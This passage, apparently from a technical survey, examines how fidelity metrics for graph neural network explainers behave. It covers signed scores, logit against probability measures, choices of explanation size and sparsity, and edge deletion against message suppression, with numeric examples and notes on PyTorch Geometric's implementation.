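A negative Fid− is arguably acceptable if someone only wants to know what supported the prediction, since they should expect one whenever the graph also contains opposing evidence. The three red edges are the correct explanation in that case, and their Fid− is −0.22. But an explanation of why the model gave "red" a probability of only 0.73 has to include the blue edges too.

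A strongly negative Fid− also inflates combined scores. On Graph-Twitter, SubgraphX had a Fid+ of 0.2836 and a FidΔ of 0.3921. More than a quarter of that FidΔ comes from the model being more confident on the explanation subgraph than on the original graph.

### Corrected mistakes in PyTorch Geometric

In the phenomenon mode of PyTorch Geometric, a removal that corrects a wrong prediction adds as much to Fid+ as one that makes a correct prediction wrong, because the function takes absolute differences. If the removal makes 20 correct predictions wrong out of 100 graphs and corrects 10 wrong ones, the function returns a Fid+ of 0.30, whereas a signed average would be 0.10. Edges that caused a mistake are useful to find when debugging the model, but phenomenon mode is meant to explain why a graph has its true label, and these edges led the model away from that label. The function returns only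 the averages, so users who want to separate the two kinds of change have to count them themselves.

### Explainers that give signed edge scores

Some explainers give negative scores to edges or nodes that oppose the target class. In *BayesGrad* (2018), a method for molecules, the size of the gradient at an atom indicates only how strongly that atom affects the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the atom's features and a baseline gives a signed score that also indicates the direction of the effect.

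Researchers then have to choose whether to rank scores by signed value, which puts the strongest support first, or by magnitude, which puts the strongest influence first, whatever its direction. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) rank nodes by signed value in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) uses absolute contributions and argues that direction has no bearing on how much a node contributes.

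Fid+ and Fid− suit the signed ranking. Suppose four edges contribute 2.0, 1.5, −1.8 and 0.3 to the score for the target class. Their total of 2.0 gives a probability of 0.88 in a two-class model.

| Top two edges | Contributions | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed value | 2.0 and 1.5 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| By magnitude | 2.0 and −1.8 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The magnitude ranking correctly identifies the two most influential edges, but their effects almost cancel when both are removed, so it fails both tests. Averaging absolute changes would not help, because the effects cancel within a single graph. To test a magnitude ranking, it would make more sense to remove the edges one at a time and record the absolute change for each.

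Other deletion tests also favour the signed order. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) delete edges from the highest score to the lowest and compare the model's output at each step with its output after random deletions. An explainer gains credit only at steps where its deletions lower the output more than random ones do. Ranking strong opposing edges at the top would lose that credit, because deleting them would raise the output.

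GNNExplainer's mask values lie between 0 and 1, so they can't show that an edge counts against the target class. In the red-and-blue experiment, GNNExplainer gave opposing edges a value of zero, the same as irrelevant ones. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* recovered this information by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target, which made it keep the opposing edges. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave scores with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the signed edge gradients, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

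The sign of an edge's gradient can change with the edge's weight. The same study lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. An edge can therefore seem to support the target class at weight 1 even though deleting it makes that class more likely.

### Label, probability, logit or margin

The size of a score, and sometimes its sign, depends on which output the researcher measures. A GNN first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Di Mauro and colleagues compare the probability of the target class with its logit $z_c$ and with its margin over all other classes:

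$$\text{margin} = z_c - \ln\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k} = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The table shows how the measures respond to four possible changes in a two-class model, where the margin is the target logit minus the other logit.

| Logits before (target, other) | Logits after | Drop in logit | Drop in margin | Drop in probability | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8, 0 | 4.6, 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0.01 | No |
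| 0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the first row, the probability is saturated, so it falls only from 99.9999% to 99% even though the removal cut the margin by two-thirds. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a language model, uses the same two probabilities to argue for measuring log-odds, which are the same as the margin here. Using the logarithm of the probability would not solve the problem, because it also changes by only 0.01.

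Saturation also hides opposing evidence. If the predicted probability on the intact graph is 0.95, removing edges can lower it by up to 0.95 but raise it by only 0.05. Probability-based scores therefore understate negative values when the model is most confident. Researchers who alter the internal values of language models have found a similar problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook components with a negative effect, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that components that demote an answer stand out in the logits but can be hard to distinguish from others near zero after the softmax.

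The target logit can also be misleading. In the third row it does not change, because only the competing class's logit does. This can easily happen with three or more classes. When *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* added green as a third colour, edges to other colours no longer had negative gradients for "red", since the model could learn the evidence for each colour separately. In the fourth row, both logits fall by 2, so the model's confidence in its prediction is unchanged even though the target logit has dropped.

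The margin gives sensible results for all four rows, but it has no upper limit, so a few saturated graphs can dominate an average. The mean drop in margin in the table is 3.3, and 70% of it comes from the first row, where the label never changed. Margins also can't be used in the characterization score, which needs values between 0 and 1.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploration, and describes discrete measures such as accuracy as a good fit for confirming a result. For GNNs, this would mean using the margin to find influential edges and the label to check whether the finished explanation preserves the decision. Mixing measures without saying so is riskier, because a comparison can change sign between the logit and the probability, as Di Mauro and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues compute node scores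 from the logit but measure fidelity on the probability.

### Keeping the target class fixed

Whichever output is used, it must be for the same class before and after the change. Di Mauro and colleagues use the class predicted on the intact graph and never recompute it. A programmer could easily get this wrong by taking the highest probability in each run, which may belong to a different class each time.

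In the four-graph example, using the highest probability instead of the target-class probability would give the wrong scores. Removing the explanation of graph 1 lowers the target-class probability from 0.90 to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. The other class now has 0.65, so the highest probability falls by only 0.25. The error is worse for graph 3. Keeping only its explanation lowers the target-class probability from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40, but the highest probability rises to 0.80, an apparent gain of 0.20. Over all four graphs, this mistake would change Fid+ from 0.25 to 0.15 and Fid− from 0.1125 to −0.0375.

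The explainer and the fidelity test also need to use the same target class. With two classes, a gain in probability for one is an equal loss for the other, so measuring the wrong class reverses the sign of every probability difference and turns a Fid+ of 0.25 into −0.25. If Fid+ is negative on nearly every graph, the target class is worth checking before looking for opposing evidence. Averaging absolute differences would hide this bug, because it changes only their sign.

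## How many edges should count as the explanation?

The calculations so far assumed a fixed set of explained edges, but most explainers return a score for every edge, so the researcher has to decide how many edges to include. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark of power-grid data, points out that no size is "good" in general and that explainers return explanations of different sizes by default. One explainer may therefore have a higher Fid+ than another because it chose better edges or because it chose more of them.

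### From scores to a set of edges

The simplest rule is a score cut-off, which keeps every edge that scores above a fixed value. The size of the explanation can then vary between graphs, so a molecule with two NO2 groups can get a larger explanation than a molecule with one. But the size also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose two explainers rank five edges in the same order, one with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, and the other with 0.55, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps three edges from the first explainer and two from the second. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps three from the first and all five from the second. The two explainers can therefore get different fidelity scores for the same ranking.

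*Zorro* (2021), which introduced an explainer that returns hard masks directly, tried three ways of converting other explainers' soft masks into hard ones. All three produced large explanations. The sizes varied most with a cut-off of 0.01 on rescaled scores, because the result depended on how each explainer distributed its scores.

Top k avoids the problem of scale by keeping the k highest-scoring edges from every explainer, but the same k covers a larger share of a small graph than of a large one. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses both the 188-graph version of MUTAG, where a molecule has about 20 edges on average, and the DD dataset, where a protein graph has about 716. The top ten edges are about half of the average molecule but 1.4% of the average protein graph.

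The number of edges in a top percentage grows with the graph, so the top 10% would be two edges in the molecule and 72 in the protein graph. However, the evidence may not grow with the graph. The "house" motif, for example, always has six edges. In a graph with 20 edges, the top 10% can include only two of them. In a graph with 100 edges, it must include at least four edges from outside the house. Rounding also matters in small graphs. Di Mauro and colleagues round up, so the top 10% of 11 edges is two edges, or 18%.

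Another option is to require a connected subgraph, as SubgraphX does. This suits a motif or a chemical group, but a connected subgraph can't include two NO2 groups at opposite ends of a molecule without the atoms between them. SubgraphX selects nodes, so the paper that introduced it, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), converted the edge masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to nodes by selecting the endpoints of their important edges. Feng and colleagues still used this conversion in 2026. It makes explanations with scattered edges look larger, because three edges that form a triangle touch three nodes, while three separate edges touch six.

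Tied scores are a problem whether an explanation keeps the top k edges or a top percentage. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that the top-k code they had inherited was unstable on graphics processors. Among edges with equal scores, it sometimes picked the first in the list and sometimes the last. In synthetic datasets, the motif's edges usually come last, because the generator attaches the motif to a finished base graph. Whether an explanation included the motif could therefore depend on the order of the list. The researchers switched to a stable version and shuffled the nodes and edges of each graph.

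Such ties are not rare. Azzolin and colleagues found that two models gave nearly the same score to every edge on a sentiment dataset and a molecular dataset. But ties do not always affect the conclusions. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their analysis with 20 random ways of breaking ties and reached the same conclusion every time.

GraphFramEx, by Amara and colleagues, lets users shrink a mask by threshold, top k or sparsity level, and PyTorch Geometric supports a hard threshold and top k. Others can reproduce a paper's fidelity scores only if it reports both the rule and its value.

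### What goes wrong with an uncut soft mask

Some evaluations give the GNN the soft mask itself instead of first converting it to a set of edges. The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric does this unless the user thresholds the mask beforehand. If every edge has weight 0.5, the explanation and its complement are the same input, so Fid+ and Fid− are equal whatever the GNN has learned.

FidΔ would then be 0, which correctly suggests that the mask is uninformative. The characterization score is less reliable here, because a mask that weights all edges equally can still get a middling 0.50 if halving the strength of every edge changes half of the predictions.

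A uniform mask with a higher weight can score even better. If every edge has weight 0.9, the retention run is close to the intact graph, while the removal run leaves each edge at 0.1. If the predicted label stays the same in the retention run but changes in the removal run, the label scores are perfect, although the mask contains no information about which edges mattered. Rathee and colleagues similarly warn that a uniform mask can seem highly faithful because it amounts to using the whole input as the explanation.

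Soft masks also bring back the problem of scale. The two explainers with identical rankings would give the GNN different inputs, and the one with more extreme scores would separate the explanation from its complement more sharply. Keeping the same number of top-ranked edges from each explainer removes this difference.

### Why the whole graph can get a perfect score

A hard mask can still include every edge. Keeping those edges leaves the input unchanged, so Fid− is exactly 0. Removing them changes the predicted class if the GNN needed edges to reach it, in which case the label version of Fid+ is 1 and the combined scores are also perfect.

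Suppose the GNN that predicts "house" unless its input contains a cycle is given a 25-edge graph with a five-node cycle. An explanation made up of the five cycle edges has a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0. The scores stay the same if the explanation adds ten other edges or includes the whole graph, so they don't distinguish the precise explanation from the useless one.

The whole graph does not always have the highest Fid+. If this GNN predicts "house" because the graph has no cycle, no deletion will change the label, and every explanation has a Fid+ of 0. Opposing evidence can also make a smaller explanation score higher. For the node with three red and two blue neighbours, removing all five edges lowers the probability of "red" from 0.73 to 0.50, which gives a Fid+ of 0.23. Removing only the three red edges gives 0.61. But the whole graph still has a Fid− of 0 in that example.

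*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) cites this bias toward redundant explanations as one reason to rely mainly on human annotations instead of fidelity. That is reasonable for a method designed to remove irrelevant edges, but agreement with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The more common solution is to report fidelity together with explanation size.

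### Comparing explainers at the same sparsity

Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. For a graph with $M$ edges and an explanation with $m$ of them,

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{m}{M}$$

A sparsity of 0.7 means that the explanation contains 30% of the edges. Papers that select nodes apply the same formula to node counts, which gives a different result for the same subgraph. Rathee and colleagues instead measure sparsity by the entropy of the mask. A lower entropy means a sparser explanation, with most of the weight on a few nodes. With natural logarithms, a mask spread evenly over five nodes has an entropy of 1.61, and one spread evenly over 100 nodes has an entropy of 4.61.

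In node classification, the sparsity of an explanation depends on which edges are counted in the denominator. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explainers, counts only the edges within the $L$ hops that an $L$-layer GNN can use. Ten edges from a neighbourhood of 40 give a sparsity of 0.75. Dividing by all 10,000 edges of a large network would give 0.999, and almost any explanation would look sparse.

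Matched sparsity means taking the same share of edges or nodes from each explainer before computing fidelity, so that differences in fidelity can't come from one explainer selecting more of the graph. Feng and colleagues compare explainers this way, as does *FSX* (2026), which introduced an explainer based on the flow of messages through a GNN. *FSX* reports that the explainer's lead in Fid+ on synthetic datasets is larger at sparsities above 0.8, where explanations contain less than a fifth of the graph, so a comparison at 0.5 would have made that lead look smaller.

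It is hard to choose the best level at which to compare explanations. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara and colleagues use the size of the annotated explanations as the reference for how many edges are informative. This is sensible on a synthetic dataset, where the motif's size is known, but it assumes that the GNN uses the whole motif. The reference would be too large for a model that needs only three of the six edges in a house motif.

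A comparison of explainers can change even over a narrow range of explanation sizes. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) tests explainers for temporal GNNs, which make predictions from time-stamped edges, at explanation ratios of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. On the Wikipedia dataset, its method, MemExplainer, had divergences of 0.059, 0.056 and 0.058, where lower is better. TempME, an older explainer, improved from 0.103 to 0.095 to 0.090 as its explanations grew. MemExplainer had the lowest divergence at all three sizes, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant only at the two smaller ones.

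### Curves, areas and averages

Researchers can plot fidelity against explanation size instead of choosing one size. The table shows the drop in target-class probability for two invented explainers as the test removes more of their top-ranked edges. The last column gives the area under each curve.

| Share of edges removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
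| Explainer A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Explainer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The areas are equal, but A finds some important edges immediately and nothing useful afterwards, while the first edges B picks hardly matter. A is better for someone who wants a short explanation. Stopping the curve at 0.3 would give A an area of 0.10 and B an area of 0.04, so A would clearly win instead of tying with B.

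This calculation uses the trapezoidal rule on the same grid as Di Mauro and colleagues, who remove 0% to 50% of the edges in steps of 10%. They do not divide the area by the width of this range. For a drop in probability, the largest possible area on this grid is 0.45, so 0.40 would be an excellent score.

*GRExplainer* (2025), another explainer for temporal GNNs, uses the area under the fidelity–sparsity curve (AUFSC):

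$$\text{AUFSC} = \int_0^{\lambda_{\max}} \text{Fid+}(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sparsity level and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest level in the evaluation, which can be at most 1. A constant Fid+ of 0.40 gives an area of 0.40 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1, but 0.12 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.3. Dividing the area by $\lambda_{\max}$ would give an average, which is easier to compare between papers.

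Reporting a separate area for each of the two tests is more informative than reporting one combined area. *ST-TGExplainer* (2026) reports a necessity area and a sufficiency area, both between 0 and 1. In its tests of four existing explainers on two datasets, the necessity areas for correct predictions were 0.01 to 0.06, while the sufficiency areas were 0.39 to 0.72. Keeping the explained edges often preserved the prediction, but removing them hardly ever changed it, possibly because the rest of the graph contained enough evidence on its own. The necessity areas were higher for incorrect predictions, at 0.08 to 0.22, and pooling correct and incorrect predictions would have hidden this difference.

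Combining the tests before computing the area can go badly wrong. PyTorch Geometric has a function that computes the area under this curve:

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{Fid+}}{1-\text{Fid−}}$$

A high Fid− is bad, but it makes the denominator smaller and the result larger. With a Fid+ of 0.5, the value is 0.5 if the explanations preserve every prediction and 1 if they preserve only half. A perfect explainer also gets 1, while an explainer with both scores at 0.9 gets 9. A curve of the characterization score would be safer because that score does not have this flaw.

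Averaging over sparsity levels also relies on every explainer changing its explanation from level to level. Chen and colleagues averaged FidΔ over sparsities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their own explainer, SeeExplainer, had the highest average on all ten datasets with both GIN and GCN. On Mutagenicity with GIN, it averaged 78.6%, and the runner-up, Eig-Search, averaged 55.6%.

But SeeExplainer chooses the size of its explanation and returns the same subgraph at every level. It divides the graph into clusters and measures how far the model's output falls when it removes each cluster or each edge between clusters. It keeps those whose removal lowers the output by more than removing the average single edge does. This threshold is low for a cluster, which can pass even if every edge in it contributes less than average. For example, if the average edge contributes 0.10, a cluster of five edges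 that contribute 0.05 each would pass with a total of 0.25.

The averages therefore don't compare explainers at equal size. At a sparsity of 0.9, a competitor may keep only a tenth of the graph, while SeeExplainer keeps whatever its rule selected. SeeExplainer's better score could come from better edges, more edges, or both. Chen and colleagues also report that its fidelity is extremely stable across sparsity levels, with deviations of around 10⁻¹⁰ on most datasets, but an explainer that always returned the whole graph would be just as stable.

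To compare self-explainable GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues compute a combined faithfulness score for the top 30%, 60% and 90% of edges and report the best of the three. This keeps one unsuitable size from lowering a model's score, but the scores of two models in the same table may come from explanations of very different sizes.

### Fid+ ignores irrelevant edges

Matching sparsity makes a comparison fairer, but neither matching sparsity nor using Fid+ shows whether the explanations are all too large. Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with a line of nodes, $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_n$, and a one-layer GNN that predicts the label of $u_1$. With one layer, only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$, so the edge between them is the only relevant one.

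The ideal explanation contains only this edge. An explanation that contains the whole line consists almost entirely of unnecessary edges, but it has the same Fid+, because removing either explanation leaves $u_1$ with no incoming message.

Robust fidelity (RFid+) does not solve the problem, even though it deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability instead of deleting them all. If that probability is 0.3, the relevant edge is deleted in 30% of the trials, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. If the test instead deletes exactly one randomly chosen edge, each irrelevant edge in the explanation makes it less likely that the relevant one is deleted.

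| Edges in the explanation, one of them relevant | Chance of a hit: delete all | Delete each with probability 0.3 | Delete exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| $n$ | 1 | 0.3 | $1/n$ |

Suppose that removing the relevant edge lowers the target-class probability by 0.60 and that removing any other edge changes nothing. Fid+ is then 0.60 and RFid+ averages 0.18, both for the ideal explanation, which contains only the relevant edge, and for one that contains nine other edges as well. Deleting exactly one edge from the explanation gives an average drop of 0.60 for the ideal explanation and 0.06 for the ten-edge one.

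The same holds with more relevant edges. If there are $r$, RFid+ removes at least one with probability $1 - 0.7^r$, regardless of the number of irrelevant edges. The proof applies to edges that have no effect on the output. In graph classification, most edges have at least a small effect, so padding an explanation may change Fid+ somewhat, but it can raise the score as easily as lower it.

### How many edges should the test delete?

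Azzolin and colleagues propose a necessity score computed by deleting a fixed number of edges, $b$, chosen at random from the explanation. If only one of the explanation's $n$ edges is relevant, the chance of deleting it is $b/n$, as long as $b$ is no larger than $n$.

Setting $b$ as a share of the explanation would bring back the original problem. A budget of 10% means one deletion from ten edges or ten from 100, and the chance of deleting a single relevant edge is 0.1 in both cases. A simulation with five relevant edges confirmed that the chance stays roughly constant as irrelevant edges accumulate, except over short ranges where rounding kept the budget fixed.

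Setting $b$ as a share of the input graph's edges causes a different problem, because the same explanation's score can then change with the number of edges outside it. For example, an explanation might have two edges, only one of which is relevant. In a graph with ten edges, a 10% budget allows one deletion, which removes the relevant edge half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, the same budget allows two deletions, which always remove it.

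Azzolin and colleagues set the budget as a share of the average graph size in the dataset. If the average is 20 edges, a 10% budget means two deletions from every explanation. The budget still adapts to the dataset, but no longer depends on the size of a particular graph or explanation.

This choice weakens the test for small explanations. If an explanation has at most $b$ edges, the test deletes all of them and is equivalent to Fid+. With two deletions, it can't distinguish an explanation that contains only one relevant edge from one that also includes an irrelevant edge. This is most likely to matter in datasets whose graphs vary widely in size, where a value of $b$ based on the average graph may be large for the smallest ones.

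The researchers tested the score on Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which each graph joins a base, such as a ladder or a tree, to one of three motifs, and the motif determines the graph's class. They took explanations from GSAT, a self-explainable GNN, and enlarged them from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. RFid+ used a deletion probability of 0.3, and the necessity score used a budget of 30% of the average graph size. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

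| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Necessity with a fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

When the explanation tripled in size, RFid+ rose slightly and the necessity score fell by more than a third. The necessity test deletes a fixed number of edges, which in a graph of average size is the entire smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one. Because that number is fixed, the fall suggests that the added edges affected the model's output less. RFid+ deletes about 9% of the graph's edges for the smaller explanation and 27% for the larger, yet its score barely changes. The 54 and the 18 are not comparable, because the two tests delete different numbers of edges.

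Azzolin and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, LECI, and on a molecular dataset, using budgets of 3%, 5% and 10%.

A fixed deletion budget also distinguishes the three explanations of the "cycle" prediction that have the same Fid+ and Fid− scores. If deleting any cycle edge changes the prediction, deleting two random edges from the explanation changes it 100% of the time when the explanation is the cycle alone, 57% of the time when it has ten extra edges, and 37% of the time when it is the whole graph.

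## What exactly happens when an edge is removed?

There are at least two ways to remove an edge. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the GNN recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, including node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph and only sets its message to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the same explanation can get different fidelity scores under the two methods.

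Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 6 and 9, to get 6. The explanation consists of the edges that carry the 3 and the 6. If a researcher deletes these edges, only the 9 is left and the average rises to 9. If the researcher instead suppresses their messages by setting them to 0, the node still averages three numbers and the result falls to 3. If the target logit equals this average, the same explanation looks like evidence against the target class under deletion but for it under suppression.

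The result of the retention test changes too. Keeping only the explained edges gives 4.5 under deletion (the average of 3 and 6) and 3 under suppression (the average of 3, 6 and 0), so the drop is either 1.5 or 3. But if the node sums its messages instead of averaging them, deletion and suppression give the same result. The sum is 18 on the intact graph, and removing the explanation leaves 9 either way.

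Deletion and suppression answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the edge being in the graph at all, which is probably what a chemist wants to know about a bond. Suppression tests whether the prediction depends on the message the edge carries, while the edge still counts toward degrees and attention. Both can take the GNN outside its training data, since deletion can create unfamiliar graphs and suppression can create internal values that no intact graph would produce.

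### When the two methods agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression always give the same output if the prediction depends only on the final node vectors and every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a zero message never changes the aggregate.
- The weight on a remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both methods start from the same node features, so in the first layer the remaining edges carry the same messages with the same weights. The zeros left by suppression don't change the aggregate, so every node gets the same new vector under both methods. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

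GIN meets both conditions because it sums messages with a weight of 1. Averaging violates the condition on zeros because a zero message still adds to the count that the sum is divided by. Taking the maximum also violates it. For example, the maximum of −2 and −1 is −1, but adding a zero raises it to 0. GCN and GATv2 use sums, which zeros don't change, but the weights in those sums depend on the other edges.

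The difference was also measured on untrained models by trying every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The table shows the largest gap in the logit. The GraphSAGE architecture can use either a sum or a mean.

| Layer | Ignores zero messages | Weights independent of other edges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | Yes | Yes | 0 |
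| GraphSAGE with a mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |

Deleting an edge in a GCN has two effects, which *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) separates. The deletion blocks the edge's message, and it lowers the degrees of the two end nodes, which increases the weights on their other edges. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, a message from a neighbour with no other edges had a weight of 0.35. Deleting the node's other two edges lowers its degree from 4 to 2, which raises that weight to 0.50 and the weight on the node's message to itself from 0.25 to 0.50. Suppressing the two edges instead would leave both weights unchanged.

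Attention works similarly. If a node gives its three incoming messages weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first edge rescales the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they still sum to 1. Suppressing the edge instead leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2, and the first message, now zero, keeps its weight of 0.5.

In the first layer of a GCN or GATv2, the whole difference between the two methods comes from these changes to the surviving messages. But a large change in the weights may not change the score much, because the effects of several messages can cancel out.

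### What common tools do

PyTorch Geometric's built-in fidelity function suppresses edges. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explainer*, the library attaches the edge mask to the model and runs the model on the full list of edges. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* shows that each layer computes its messages, multiplies them by the mask, and then aggregates them. A GCN applies its degree weights before this multiplication. Self-loops that a layer adds get a mask value of 1, so a node always keeps its own message.

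In the averaging example, the function would therefore use 3 rather than 9. To measure deletion instead, a researcher has to remove the edges from the edge list and run the model on the shorter list. Two papers can report "Fid+" for the same GCN and explanations but use different methods of removing edges.

Other tools, such as *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021), delete edges. It searches for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class, recomputing the degrees after each deletion but keeping the self-loops. It needed fewer than three deletions on average across three synthetic datasets. With a GCN, an edge can end up in such a set partly because deleting it increases the weights on other edges, and not only because its own message is lost.

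A paper's formula does not always show whether edges are deleted or suppressed. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, multiply the adjacency matrix, which records the edges between nodes, by the edge mask. With a hard mask, this deletes edges if the GNN computes node degrees from the masked matrix, but suppresses them if it keeps the original degrees.

### Replacing the message instead of zeroing it

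Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a message. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) noted in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* that a GNN trained on graphs with high node degrees may become unstable when many edges are missing. In such a GNN, an edge can be superfluous "for all purposes other than normalization". Their explainer, GraphMask, keeps such an edge but replaces its message with a baseline vector learned for each layer from many examples.

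Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, object that suppression also makes the messages smaller overall. They measure the size of a layer's messages by the average of their squared lengths. In the example, the squares are 9, 36 and 81, so suppressing the first two messages leaves 81 of 126, or 64%. The output may then change because the signals are weaker rather than because the model lost the information on those edges. They call this Scale Drift. They observed it in GCN and GIN even when the mask was the annotated explanation, so a poor choice of edges was not the cause.

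The gap also grew from layer to layer in their experiments. They give a theorem that the messages shrink in every layer, but this can't hold beyond the first layer without further assumptions. For example, if a node receives messages of 3 and −3, the two cancel out, so suppressing the −3 makes the node's aggregate larger.

Their alternative replaces a blocked message with a random vector of the same norm. The messages in the example are single numbers, so each blocked message keeps its size and gets a random sign. The table compares the four options, with an invented baseline of 5 for GraphMask.

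| Treatment of the 3 and the 6 | Numbers averaged | Result | Change from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the edges | 9 | 9 | +3 |
| Set the messages to zero | 0, 0, 9 | 3 | −3 |
| Use a learned baseline | 5, 5, 9 | 6.33 | +0.33 |
| Use random messages of the same length | ±3, ±6, 9 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | −6 to 0 |

The four possible results in the last row average 3, the same as the result of suppression. Random messages keep their full size in each run, but they do not change the average input to a node in the first layer. They also make the score depend on chance, so a researcher needs several runs to get a stable score.

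### Zeroed features and isolated nodes

Some explainers select nodes rather than edges, so the metric needs a way to remove nodes. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* keeps the left-out nodes and their edges in the graph but sets the nodes' features to zero, arguing that GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. PyTorch Geometric does the same when an explanation includes a node mask.

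Zeroing a node's features removes less than deleting its edges does, because the node still counts toward its neighbours' degrees and can still pass on information from other nodes. In a chain A–B–C, a two-layer GNN can carry A's features to C through B even if B's features are zero. Zero can also be a meaningful value. An electric charge of zero means neutral, for example, whereas all zeros in a code for atom type means no known element.

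Deleting edges can leave nodes with no edges. In graph classification, the model still pools the vectors of these isolated nodes. If a test deletes every bond of an NO2 group, the nitrogen and the two oxygens remain in the input, and a GNN that relies on atom types may hardly change its prediction. An explanation that selects these bonds would then get a low Fid+ even though the group was important.

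Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, measured how much isolated nodes can affect accuracy. They trained new GNNs on graphs that contained only the edges an explainer ranked highest, and tested them on intact graphs. When the training graphs kept very few edges but all their nodes, the paper reports accuracies of 65% on MUTAG and 85% on ENZYME, a dataset of enzymes in six classes. Dropping the isolated nodes lowered these to 17% and 65%. On two datasets without node features, dropping them made little difference.

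The paper may have swapped the two datasets here. Random guessing among ENZYME's six classes would give 17% accuracy. About two-thirds of the molecules in this version of MUTAG belong to one class, so always predicting that class would give about 65%. If the datasets were swapped, dropping the isolated nodes reduced both models to roughly the level of guessing, and nearly all of their apparent skill came from those nodes, not the selected edges.

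Rezaei and colleagues recommend dropping isolated nodes, because a lone atom means nothing in a molecule and the test is supposed to measure the importance of edges. However, dropping these nodes also removes their features, so the score no longer measures the effect of the edges alone. Deletion and suppression can then differ even in a GIN, since suppression leaves every node in place. Di Mauro and colleagues keep all nodes under both methods.

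A model may also still get information from an edge whose weight is set to zero. Amara and colleagues removed 90% of the edges in MUTAG graphs, in the order given by the annotated explanations, and then trained the model further on the result. Accuracy fell by 28% when they deleted the edges and by only 10% when they set the edge weights to zero. They concluded that the model could still learn from the masked edges, and prefer to delete edges instead. This requires a model in which a zero-weight edge still has some effect, for example through degrees or attention, which would not be the case in a plain GIN.

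### Does the choice change which explanation scores better?

An explainer can also remove edges by either method when it computes edge scores. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether an explanation scores better when the fidelity test removes edges the same way the explainer did.

Integrated Gradients, which gradually raises the edge strengths, was used to rank the edges in two ways. For the deletion-based ranking, the strengths were applied before the GNN computed its degree weights or attention. For the suppression-based ranking, they were applied to the finished messages. Each ranking was then tested by removing its top 10% to 50% of edges, once by deletion and once by suppression, and measuring the area under the curve of the drop in the target logit.

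The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. The researchers trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

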